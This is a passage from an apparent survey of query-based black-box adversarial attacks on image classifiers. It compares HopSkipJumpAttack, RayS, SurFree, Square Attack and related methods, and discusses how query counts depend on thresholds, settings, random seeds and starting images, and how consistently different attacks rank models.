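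Image size affects the accuracy of the gradient estimate much more than the length of the binary search. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 colour values, the binary search takes 18 queries, compared with 26 for the larger image. But with the same batch of 100 probes, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.14, about seven times as high as for the larger image.

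### HopSkipJumpAttack's results

The table gives the median distances Chen and colleagues measured for both goals and both norms when attacking the 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Norm | Images | Goal | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
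| ℓ2 | ImageNet | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | Untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | Targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

Based on the query counts above, 1,000 queries are enough for about five iterations of the ℓ2 attack on ImageNet, 5,000 for about 16, and 20,000 for about 42. Because the batches keep growing, twenty times as many queries allow only about eight times as many iterations.

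On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack's median ℓ2 distance falls from 4.5 times the untargeted attack's after 1,000 queries to 1.6 times after 20,000. On ImageNet, the ratio rises from 7 to 13. One likely reason is that the targeted attack starts from an unrelated photograph instead of a noisy copy of the original. Chen and colleagues suspect that the attack can then get stuck near a point on the boundary where no small move helps, even though other boundary points are much closer to the original. On ImageNet, the distances were still falling when the budget of 25,000 queries ran out.

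### RayS and the search over sign patterns

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate and searches a finite set of directions instead. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attack may as well move every colour value by the full amount, up or down, and earlier experiments had found that strong attacks mostly do this. RayS therefore considers only directions made up of +1s and −1s. The cat photograph has 2^150,528 of them, far too many to try them all. Each direction defines a ray from the original image, and the attacker looks for the ray that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance.

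The attacker starts with a direction that has the same sign everywhere, and records the best direction so far and its distance *r* to the boundary. Each proposal flips the signs in one block of the image, and one query tests the new direction at distance *r*. If the network still outputs "tabby cat", the attacker drops the proposal. If the label is wrong, the new ray has crossed the boundary sooner, and a binary search finds the shorter distance. This test saves most of the queries that bad proposals would otherwise use. The attack assumes that a ray still on the correct side at distance *r* has not passed through a thin misclassified region on the way.

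The attacker first flips the whole pattern, then flips it in smaller and smaller blocks: halves, quarters, eighths and so on. This relies on the same similarity between neighbouring pixels that Bandits and Square Attack exploit. Each block takes at least one query, so a budget of 10,000 queries runs out before the blocks in the cat photograph get smaller than about 18 colour values.

With that budget and ε = 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet images against ResNet-50, with a median of 296 queries. Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 19.9% in the same test. That rate is hard to reconcile with the table above, where HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance on ResNet-50 had already fallen to 0.017 after 5,000 queries. It is also much lower than later results from Debenedetti and colleagues imply. They found that HopSkipJumpAttack needed 3,591 queries to bring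 the median distance down to 8/255, while RayS needed 328. RayS therefore seems to need fewer queries, although Chen and Gu's success rate for HopSkipJumpAttack is probably too low.

RayS makes fast progress at first, but it accepts only immediate improvements and, as Debenedetti and colleagues observe, fails to find very small changes. HopSkipJumpAttack therefore overtakes it if the query budget is large enough.

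### SurFree and the circle

While HopSkipJumpAttack spends a batch of 100 to 300 queries on estimating a gradient, its best image does not improve. Plotted against queries, the distance therefore has long flat stretches between drops. Maho and colleagues argue that smaller batches do not slow the attack down, since rougher estimates give smaller but more frequent improvements. Their own attack therefore spends no queries on estimating gradients.

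SurFree searches one plane of the image space at a time. The plane contains the original image *x*, the current boundary point and a random direction *v* perpendicular to the line between them. If the boundary crosses this plane as a straight line, the boundary point closest to *x* is the foot of the perpendicular from *x* to that line, which lies on the circle whose diameter runs from *x* to the current point. The attacker therefore has to search only this circle, where one angle θ specifies each point. Moving by θ reduces the distance to *x* from *D* to *D* cos θ, a cut of 13% at 30 degrees.

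For each random direction, SurFree tries a large angle on one side and then the other, because the attacker does not know which way to turn. It then tries two-thirds of that angle on each side, then one-third. If all six queries fail, the attacker drops that direction and makes the angles 2% smaller for the next. If one succeeds, a binary search of at most ten queries refines the angle. Each direction takes at most 16 queries, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack needs at least 126 for its first iteration on ImageNet.

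Much of SurFree's speed comes from how it draws the direction *v*. When Maho and colleagues drew directions freely over all pixels, the mean ℓ2 distance on ImageNet after 1,000 queries was 17.20. The distance fell to 10.22 when they drew them from smooth patterns, using the transform behind JPEG and shaping them to the content of the photograph. The network and the geometry of the search were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from general knowledge about photographs.

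### From distance curves to query counts

None of these four attacks has a natural finishing line. Each produces an ever closer misclassified image for as long as the attacker keeps paying, so its output is a curve of distance against queries. Let *D*(*k*, *x*) be the smallest distance from *x* to any misclassified image among the first *k* queries. The query count is then

Q_A(*f*, *x*, ε) = the smallest *k* for which *D*(*k*, *x*) ≤ ε.

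A query count is defined only once a distance threshold ε is chosen. The median count is then the number of queries at which the curve of median distances falls to ε. A curve of mean distances can't be used this way, because a few images with large distances can keep the mean above ε long after most of the others have fallen below it.

In HopSkipJumpAttack's results, the median query count depends heavily on the distance threshold ε. For untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50, the same runs give a median of at most 1,000 queries if ε is 9.75, at most 5,000 if ε is 2.30 and at most 20,000 if ε is 0.84.

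The choice of ε can even decide which attack looks more efficient. In the same experiments by Chen and colleagues, Opt Attack's median distance was 13.91 after 5,000 queries and 5.26 after 20,000, while Boundary Attack's was 31.95 and then 2.71. Opt Attack therefore needs fewer queries than Boundary Attack when ε = 15, but more when ε = 4. An attack's lead can also disappear as the number of queries grows. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance was 2.46 after 1,000 queries and Boundary Attack's was 6.14, but after 20,000 queries they were 1.48 and 1.50.

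Maho and colleagues report the share of ImageNet images that each attack brought within three ℓ2 distances. They ran all the attacks against an 18-layer ResNet, starting from the same misclassified images.

| ε | Attack | Within 500 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| 30 | SurFree | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 13% | 23% | 40% |
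| 10 | SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |
| 5 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 7% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | SurFree | 23% | 31% | 50% |

After 2,000 queries, the two attacks have succeeded on nearly the same number of images at ε = 30, but SurFree has succeeded on almost four times as many at ε = 5. Reporting a single query count for each attack would not show that the gap between them depends on ε.

One way out is to fix the number of queries and report the distance instead. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, do this with a budget of 5,000, and measure the distance at which the network's accuracy falls to half its original value. Against EfficientNet, another image classifier, SurFree and RayS had levelled off within 3,000 queries, while two other attacks, GeoDA and QEBA, were still improving after 5,000. A flat curve removes some of the arbitrariness, since a somewhat larger budget would give the same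 answer. But it shows only that the attack has run out of improvements. SurFree settled at a much lower distance than RayS on the same network, so closer misclassified images existed than those RayS had found. (The comparison used an ℓ2 measure, which puts RayS at a disadvantage.)

Debenedetti and colleagues made the conversion in the usual direction for several attacks on ResNet-50. They also recorded how each attack divides its queries between single probes and searches for the distance to the boundary.

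| Attack | Threshold for the median distance | Single probes | Distance searches | Queries to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack | ℓ2, 10 | 2% | 98% | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2, 10 | 100% | 0% | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2, 10 | 77% | 23% | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ2, 10 | 93% | 7% | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92% | 8% | 3,591 |
| RayS | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36% | 64% | 328 |

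How the attacks divide their queries explains part of the spread in their results. Opt Attack, its successor Sign-OPT, and HopSkipJumpAttack all estimate a gradient, but Opt Attack runs a full binary search along every random direction, while the other two check a single label per direction. RayS, like Opt Attack, uses most of its queries on distance searches, but it does well because it searches only along directions that a quick test has already shown to be better.

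Even with ε fixed at 10, the figures differ from those of other laboratories. HopSkipJumpAttack took 1,752 queries here, fewer than 1,000 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and more than 2,000 in those by Maho and colleagues, though on a smaller network. The gap is wider for Boundary Attack. Against ResNet-50, it reached a median distance of 10 after 4,555 queries in one laboratory but was still at 31.95 after 5,000 in the other.

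## How settings, starting points and chance change the count for one attack

Changing an attack's settings, starting image or random numbers can change its query count, even when the model stays the same. The notation Q_A(*f*, *x*, ε) doesn't show this variation because it represents the attack as one fixed procedure.

### Square Attack's design choices

*Square Attack* includes an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to measure how much each part contributes. The ablation compared ten versions of the ℓ∞ attack on 1,000 ImageNet images against the same ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the average query counts all cover the same images.

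| Shape of each change | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per colour value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour value | Uniform random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per colour value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
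| Square | One for the whole square | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Uniform random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels into a square cuts the average on ResNet-50 from 401 queries to 153, and using one sign per colour channel cuts it again to 73. The scattered-pixel version needs over five times as many queries as the final one, although all ten versions are random searches that use the same scores and work within the same limit. The finished attack averaged 31 queries on VGG-16-BN, the easiest of the three ImageNet networks tested, and 197 on Inception-v3, the hardest. Redesigning the attack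 therefore changed the count on ResNet-50 almost as much as switching networks changed it for the finished attack.

The starting pattern affects the median proportionally more than the average. With square updates, vertical stripes cut the median from 26 queries to 11, but the average only from 91 to 73. With scattered pixels, stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 but raise the average slightly. A good starting pattern probably lets the attack succeed almost at once on easy images, while the average depends mainly on hard images, for which the attack still has to search.

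In the ℓ2 version, the starting pattern hardly mattered. Four different patterns gave averages between 616 and 696 queries. Drawing a random sign for every colour value had a larger effect, raising the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%.

### Chance and the choice of images

The researchers ran Square Attack ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, to measure how much the count varies. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs. The MNIST network had adversarial training, meaning its training included adversarial examples to make it more robust.

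| Target | Norm and ε | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ℓ2, 5 | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Adversarially trained network, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Adversarially trained network, MNIST | ℓ2, 2 | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

On ResNet-50, chance makes little difference to the average, but this stability comes from averaging over many images. Suppose the count for image *i* in run *r* is

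Q_ir = μ + a_i + e_ir,

where μ is the overall average, a_i is the extra difficulty of image *i*, and e_ir is the luck of that run. If an experimenter draws *n* images at random and attacks each *R* times, the variance of the resulting average is

σ_a²/*n* + σ_e²/(*nR*),

where σ_a and σ_e are the standard deviations of the two terms.

If only the seed changes and the images stay the same, the first term drops out and the average varies with a standard deviation of σ_e/√*n*. A standard deviation of 2 queries over roughly 1,000 images implies that σ_e is about 60. The count from a single run on one image is therefore very noisy compared with an average of 72 queries, although a few hard images probably cause much of that noise.

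Repeating runs on the same images reduces only the second term of the formula, while adding new images reduces both. With a fixed total of 1,000 runs, attacking 1,000 images once each therefore gives a better estimate of the average over photographs in general than attacking 100 images ten times each. Estimating the count for the cat photograph in particular requires repeating the attack on it.

Averaging evens out differences between images only if the sample represents the images of interest. In ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 616 queries over all the images on which it succeeded, but 287 over those on which the Bandits and SimBA attacks also succeeded. Judging by the three attacks' failure rates, this restriction excluded at most about a fifth of the images. A sample with few hard images could therefore give a much lower average for the same attack on the same network.

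The ℓ∞ average on the robust MNIST network varied by 16% between runs. The researchers suggest that a lucky start or a lucky change matters more on a robust model. The small sample may also contribute, since about 87% of the images withstood the attack and the average therefore covers at most 130 successes out of 1,000. One more success after 6,000 queries would raise the average by about 44 queries, nearly the whole standard deviation.

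An attacker can also exploit chance by running the attack again. In their main MNIST test, the researchers ran Square Attack 50 times on each image, with 20,000 queries per run, and counted a success if any run worked. Repeated runs are a sensible way to look for adversarial examples, but they can take a million queries per image, and counting only the successful run would leave out most of them.

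### Settings and the cost of tuning

More runs and more images give a more precise average query count for one choice of settings, but they don't show whether another choice would need fewer queries. Q\* is a minimum over attacks, and each choice of settings defines a slightly different attack, so estimating Q\* requires searching for the best settings rather than averaging over them.

Square Attack's main setting is *p*, the fraction of the image that a square covers at the start. On ResNet-50, the researchers tried ten values of *p* from 0.0125 to 0.4, and the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on every image at every value. Across this 32-fold range, the average stayed below 140 queries, less than double its best value of 73, and the median stayed below 20. The ℓ2 attack was similarly stable between 0.05 and 0.4 and slightly worse below 0.05.

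This is reassuring for untargeted attacks on an ordinary network, but the best value of *p* depends on the task. The researchers used *p* = 0.01 for targeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception-v3 and 0.3 against a defence that averages the model's answers over random changes to the input. Using the standard value of 0.05 everywhere might overestimate the number of queries needed to attack some of these targets.

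Tuning also takes queries. The researchers note that even a rough search over *p* would take too many queries to be practical against an unknown model. Their own test covered ten values on up to 1,000 images, or roughly a million queries, none of which are included in the average of 73. An attacker could tune on a surrogate instead, but the result would depend on how closely the surrogate resembled the target.

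If an experimenter tries ten settings and reports the lowest average, that average may be low partly by chance. This hardly matters when the standard deviation is 2 queries, but it could matter when the standard deviation is 47. Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting the count on another avoids the problem.

Chen and colleagues derived HopSkipJumpAttack's settings from theory to avoid tuning, and they describe the attack as free of hyperparameters, meaning settings that a user has to choose. In their tests on CIFAR-10, shrinking the step in proportion to 1/√*t* worked best, and constant steps did worse. Searching for the best step length in every iteration used extra queries at first but eventually gave about the same rate of progress. They also tested random probes from a hundredth to 100 times the recommended length, and the recommended length gave the most accurate gradient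 estimates on average.

When Debenedetti and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack, they set the parameter that controls the binary search's tolerance to 10,000 because this gave better results. They took the value from *Preprocessors Matter!* (2022), in which Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini study decision-based attacks on complete machine-learning systems. They also used that paper's search settings for Opt Attack and Sign-OPT but left Boundary Attack at its defaults, so their comparison uses tuned settings for only three of these four attacks.

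Some defaults are nearly optimal. Sign-OPT normally tests 200 random directions for each gradient estimate. Debenedetti and colleagues tried smaller numbers, and from the ratios they report, the best one reduced total queries by about 6%. That is small compared with the fivefold range in Square Attack's ablation. Changing a number in an existing design may often matter less than changing the design, but these tests are too few to establish a rule.

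### Better starting images

In a decision-based attack, a starting image closer to the original can save queries. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021) argue in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* that the usual random noise contains large areas that contribute nothing to the misclassification. Boundary Attack reduces the noise across the whole image at once, so if one region needs its noise to keep the image misclassified, the attack cannot reduce the noise much elsewhere either.

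Their method, PAR, removes the noise one patch at a time:

1. It divides the noisy image into large patches and records how much noise each contains.

2. It restores the original pixels in the patch with the most noise and makes one query. If the label is still wrong, the patch stays clean. Otherwise the noise goes back, and PAR leaves that patch alone for the rest of the round.

3. Once it has tried every noisy patch, it halves the patch size and starts another round on the noise that remains.

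4. It stops when the patches reach a minimum size or the queries run out. Another attack can then continue from the resulting image.

Shi and colleagues tested PAR with seven existing attacks, giving each the same number of queries with and without PAR. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for six of the attacks on a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The random starting images had a median distance of 40.52, and PAR alone reduced this to 4.33.

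| Attack | Starting from random noise | Starting from PAR's image |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 16.37 | 3.64 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.96 | 3.54 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 5.22 | 2.43 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 3.69 | 2.10 |
| SurFree | 3.05 | 2.18 |
| CAB | 2.36 | 1.24 |

HopSkipJumpAttack gains the most from starting at PAR's image, but most of that gain comes from PAR itself. PAR alone reached a median distance of 4.33, and running HopSkipJumpAttack from there reduced it to 3.64. Across the attacks, the worst median distance is seven times the best without PAR and three times the best with it. SurFree beats Biased Boundary Attack when both start from random noise but falls slightly behind when both start from PAR's image. Some of the apparent difference between search methods is therefore a difference in how well they perform from a poor starting point.

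A better starting point does not help every attack. On ResNet-18, with images from the smaller Tiny-ImageNet collection, PAR reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance from 0.96 to 0.40 but reduced SurFree's only from 0.143 to 0.140. On one of the other transformers, SurFree's median rose from 0.95 to 1.01. SurFree may already remove much of the unnecessary noise, leaving little for PAR to remove.

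These results give distances at a fixed number of queries, so they do not translate directly into query counts. But if PAR lowers an attack's median distance at a given number of queries, the median number of queries needed to reach some distance thresholds must fall too. In their targeted comparisons, Chen and colleagues gave every attack the same starting image, which removes one source of variation between attacks but does not show how each would perform from its best start.

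### Processing that the attacker doesn't know about

A deployed classifier may round, resize or otherwise process an image before analysing it. An attacker who is unaware of this can waste queries on changes that the processing removes. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the target rounded each pixel of an MNIST digit to 0 or 1, then labelled the result with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Over 91% of MNIST pixels are above 0.9 or below 0.1, so changing one of these by less than 0.4 has no effect.

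HopSkipJumpAttack, with the same settings as elsewhere, needed about 3,000 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 3. Boundary Attack was still at a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries. Neither attack used the fact that only 784 on-or-off values mattered. An attacker who knew this could search those values directly and might need fewer queries, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Debenedetti and colleagues had a similar problem when they used RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images. The service accepted only 8-bit images, so they had to raise the binary search's tolerance from 0.001 to 1/255, and RayS could no longer detect smaller improvements. It reached a median distance of 32/255, which is a visible change. The researchers think this rounding explains why the detector was much harder to evade than the models in their laboratory. If so, part of the apparent robustness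 came from the image format, and an attack designed for 8-bit images might do better.

Mistakes in image processing can also change the results. When the original Bandits code selected its images, it skipped standardisation, the rescaling of colour values that the network expects. With the error fixed, *Square Attack* reports an ℓ∞ failure rate of 2.0% on VGG-16-BN, compared with the published 8.4%. For ℓ2 attacks on Inception-v3, the average fell from 1,858 queries to 1,486. This rerun used fewer images than the original study, which may explain a little of the difference.

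### Two results for Boundary Attack

Chen et al. and Debenedetti et al. report results for Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 that differ by more than chance can easily explain, and neither paper accounts for the gap. Both groups also ran two other attacks, and those results help narrow down the possible causes.

| Attack | Chen and colleagues: distance after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 | Debenedetti and colleagues: queries to reach 10 |
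|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 1,752 |
| Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 4,555 |

Chen and colleagues attacked 100 photographs from ten randomly chosen classes, while Debenedetti and colleagues attacked 500 from ImageNet's validation set. With 100 images, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 40th to the 60th image in order of distance, so some disagreement is normal. But if Chen and colleagues' photographs had been harder, HopSkipJumpAttack should also have been slower in their experiments, and it was faster, reaching a distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries. The Opt Attack results are compatible, since the count of 9,731 is in line with the distances at 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

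A difference in the network's weights has the same problem as an explanation, because it would have to make ResNet-50 harder to fool with one attack and easier with another. This suggests a cause specific to Boundary Attack, such as its code or settings. Chen and colleagues used the publicly available code with its suggested settings. Debenedetti and colleagues used the version in Foolbox, a software library of attacks, with default settings. The code or its defaults may have changed in the four years between the papers, so the two versions may differ even though both sound like the standard attack.

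The starting image seems a less likely cause. Chen and colleagues started from noisy copies of the photographs, which they describe as Foolbox's default for Boundary Attack. If Debenedetti and colleagues also used that default, both groups started the same way.

Boundary Attack's slow start in the earlier experiments is another clue. Its median distance on ImageNet fell by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then by 92% between 5,000 and 20,000. The untargeted ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10's ResNet and on MNIST followed the same pattern, with falls of 16% and 11% followed by 88% and 72%. The attack may have begun with steps of the wrong length and needed thousands of queries to adjust them. This is only a guess, but running both versions of the code on the same photographs and recording their step lengths would test it.

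The disagreement makes little difference to the upper bound on Q\*, because HopSkipJumpAttack needed fewer queries than Boundary Attack in both sets of experiments. It matters more for claims about progress, because at a median distance of 10, Chen and colleagues found HopSkipJumpAttack more than five times as efficient as Boundary Attack, while Debenedetti and colleagues found it only 2.6 times as efficient.

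## Whether different attacks rank the same models alike

Bandits needs about ten times as many queries as Square Attack on ResNet-50, so at most one of the two counts can be close to the minimum. Both could still be useful for comparing models if the two attacks found the same models hard. In its strictest form, this idea amounts to

Q_A(*f*) = c_A · *h*(*f*),

where Q_A(*f*) is attack A's typical count on model *f*, c_A depends only on the attack and *h*(*f*) only on the model. An inefficient attack would have a large c_A, but the ratio between two models' counts would be the same for every attack. A weaker form requires only that all attacks put the models in the same order.

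### Three ImageNet networks

*Square Attack* gives the average query counts of several untargeted score-based attacks on three ImageNet networks, using 1,000 photographs and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, the two DFO attacks use evolutionary algorithms, and SimBA tests one direction at a time from a fixed set. The last column shows the ratio of the count for the hardest network to the count for the easiest.

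| Norm and ε | Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 | 2.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | DFO, continuous | 630 | 270 | 219 | 2.9 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | DFO, discrete | 424 | 417 | 211 | 2.0 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 | 5.0 |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 | 6.4 |
| ℓ2, 5 | Bandits | 1,486 | 939 | 511 | 2.9 |
| ℓ2, 5 | SimBA | 651 | 582 | 452 | 1.4 |
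| ℓ2, 5 | Square Attack | 1,100 | 616 | 377 | 2.9 |

All eight rows put Inception-v3 first, ResNet-50 second and VGG-16-BN last. If five ℓ∞ attacks each ranked three networks at random, all five would agree about once in 1,296 tries. These attacks are not independent, since they were tested on the same networks and share several ideas, but their agreement is unlikely to be chance.

The ratio between two models' query counts, however, depends on the attack. Discrete DFO needs almost the same number of queries for Inception-v3 as for ResNet-50, while SignHunter needs 3.7 times as many for Inception-v3. The order of the attacks also depends on the network. Discrete DFO needs fewer queries than SignHunter on Inception-v3 but more than three times as many on ResNet-50. The strict form of the idea therefore fails even on undefended networks.

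On a logarithmic scale, the choice of attack accounts for about 63% of the variation in the 15 ℓ∞ average query counts, and the choice of network accounts for about 30%. The remaining 6% or so comes from particular attacks doing unusually well or badly on particular networks. These shares would change with a different selection of attacks or networks.

The attacks agree less on how the networks rank by median query count than by average. SignHunter's median is 39 queries on ResNet-50 and 43 on VGG-16-BN, which reverses the order of the two networks, though a gap of four queries could easily be chance. Discrete DFO has a median of 20 on both Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. Rankings by failure rate differ more often. In five of the eight rows, the attack fails on more images with VGG-16-BN than with ResNet-50, although in four of those rows the gap is 0.6 percentage points or less. The exception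 is the ℓ2 version of Bandits, which needs the fewest queries on average against VGG-16-BN but fails on 10.2% of images with that network, compared with 9.8% with Inception-v3 and 6.8% with ResNet-50.

This can happen because the averages cover only successful attacks and so leave out the hardest images. On the images that all three ℓ2 attacks broke, Square Attack's ratio between Inception-v3 and VGG-16-BN falls from 2.9 to 1.6, close to SimBA's 1.5. Some of the disagreement between attacks therefore comes from averaging over different images.

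Three networks are also too few for a demanding test of whether attacks rank models alike. Inception-v3 normally takes images 299 pixels wide instead of 224, so an ℓ2 limit of 5 allows a change about a quarter smaller per colour value. This may partly explain why it appears harder to attack under that norm.

### Eight models on CIFAR-10

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, the basis of the ARES benchmark. They attacked eight CIFAR-10 models with three score-based methods, NES, SPSA and NAttack, allowing up to 20,000 queries. NES and SPSA both estimate gradients but draw their random directions from different distributions. NAttack instead learns a distribution of changes that are likely to fool the model.

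The table shows the median ℓ∞ distance of the smallest successful change each attack found. A larger distance means the model was harder to fool with that attack.

| Model | Defence | NES | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | Random noise inside the network | 0.293 | 0.208 | 0.031 |
| TRADES | Adversarial training | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| PGD-AT | Adversarial training | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
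| Convex | Training for provable robustness | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| ADP | Several networks trained to differ | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Res-56 | None | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| DeepDefense | Training penalty | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| JPEG | Compression of the input | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for an exact match. For *n* models without ties it is

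ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. NES and SPSA produce the same order, so ρ = 1. NAttack swaps RSE and TRADES and leaves everything else in place, which gives ρ = 1 − 12/504, or 0.98, with either of the others. These figures come from distances at a fixed budget, not from query counts, but they test the same claim about ranking.

The correlation of 0.98 is due largely to the choice of models. Apart from RSE, the NES distances range from 0.001 to 0.055, and almost any competent attack would separate an undefended network from one with adversarial training. The order of the most robust models matters more to someone choosing a defence, and among RSE, TRADES and PGD-AT alone, the correlation between NES and NAttack is only 0.5. The perfect agreement between NES and SPSA is also weak evidence that different attacks rank models alike,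 since the two methods are nearly identical.

RSE is an exception to the pattern. Switching from NES to NAttack divides the median distance by between 1.4 and 2 for six of the other models, but by more than nine for RSE. (JPEG's ratio is unknown because its distance rounds to zero.) Dong and colleagues attribute RSE's resistance to its random predictions, which make the gradient estimates of NES and SPSA useless. A white-box attack reduced RSE's distance further, to 0.018, about half the distance for TRADES. RSE therefore ranked first under NES and SPSA largely because those two attacks were weak against it.

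Two other defences show a similar reversal. *Square Attack* reports the share of MNIST digits that models trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing still classified correctly under attack. Under Bandits, the share was 33.3% for clean logit pairing and 37.3% for logit squeezing, and under SignHunter it was 62.1% and 65.7%. Under Square Attack it was 6.1% and 2.6%, so logit squeezing was the weaker defence against that attack. The gaps between the two models are small enough that chance may have played a part, but SignHunter's results alone would have made both models look fairly robust.

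Even under one attack, the ranking can change with the perturbation limit, ε. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES kept more of its accuracy than PGD-AT under white-box attacks at ε = 0.05, but less at ε = 0.15. They therefore recommend plotting a model's accuracy against the perturbation limit and against the number of queries, instead of comparing models at a single setting.

In ROBIC, in contrast, Maho and colleagues summarise each model by one distance. They found that accuracy falls roughly as η(*D*) = η(0)·e^(−λ*D*), where *D* is the distance allowed and λ is a constant for each model and attack. If this were exact, two models' accuracies, each divided by its starting value, could not cross as *D* grows. The formula fits their ImageNet results very well on average, but some pairs of models, such as TRADES and PGD-AT, do not behave this way.

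### Twenty-nine attacks and five architectures

In *BlackboxBench*, the widest comparison of attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks in one code base. To compare architectures, they ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on five ImageNet networks and divided each attack's average query count by its success rate. A higher result means the model is harder to attack, but it does not show whether the attack needed many queries or often failed.

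For most of the attacks, ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16 were harder than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3's rank varied more. For some attacks, including Sign-OPT, Bandits, AdvFlow and Parsimonious, it was at least as hard as the two newer networks. So mostly the same networks rank near the top and bottom across attacks, but the order within the upper group depends partly on the attack. Zheng and colleagues plot these ratios without calculating a rank correlation.

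The choice of test images probably explains little of the disagreement between attacks. Zheng and colleagues repeated their evaluation on five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per class, and the attacks kept the same order. Results for individual images varied much more.

To some extent, the same images are also hard for different attacks. On ResNet-50, every attack either failed on certain photographs or needed many queries. Zheng and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the decision boundaries and found that these photographs lay far from the boundary, whereas the easy ones lay close to it or among several competing labels. This may explain why unrelated attacks often rank models alike, since a distant boundary makes any attack harder. However, the slices cover only a few images and two of the 150,528 dimensions, so they illustrate this explanation but do little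 to test it.

Distance cannot be the whole explanation either. Zheng and colleagues note that PGD, a white-box attack, can succeed on images where NES fails or needs far more effort. An adversarial example exists within the limit for these images, but the right direction is hard to find without gradients. Attacks that search in different ways can therefore rank models differently.

### Attacks that swap places as the budget grows

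Using the most efficient attack on every model would avoid some of these disagreements, but which attack is most efficient often depends on the budget.

*RED-Attack* (2019) introduces a decision-based attack for small query budgets. The attack uses a binary search to find a misclassified image near the decision boundary, changes a few randomly chosen pixels, and checks whether this moves the image towards or away from the original. It then moves in whichever direction reduces the distance, halving the step size to find a suitable length. The paper tests the attack on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

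With 1,000 queries, the squared ℓ2 distance of RED-Attack's adversarial images was on average 96.1% lower than Boundary Attack's, which makes the distance itself roughly a fifth as large. With 100,000 queries, Boundary Attack found the better images, though *RED-Attack* gives no figures for this many queries. Boundary Attack's slow start helps explain the reversal. In one example, its squared distance was 94.9 with a maximum of 1,000 iterations and 1.51 with 10,000. One iteration can take several queries.

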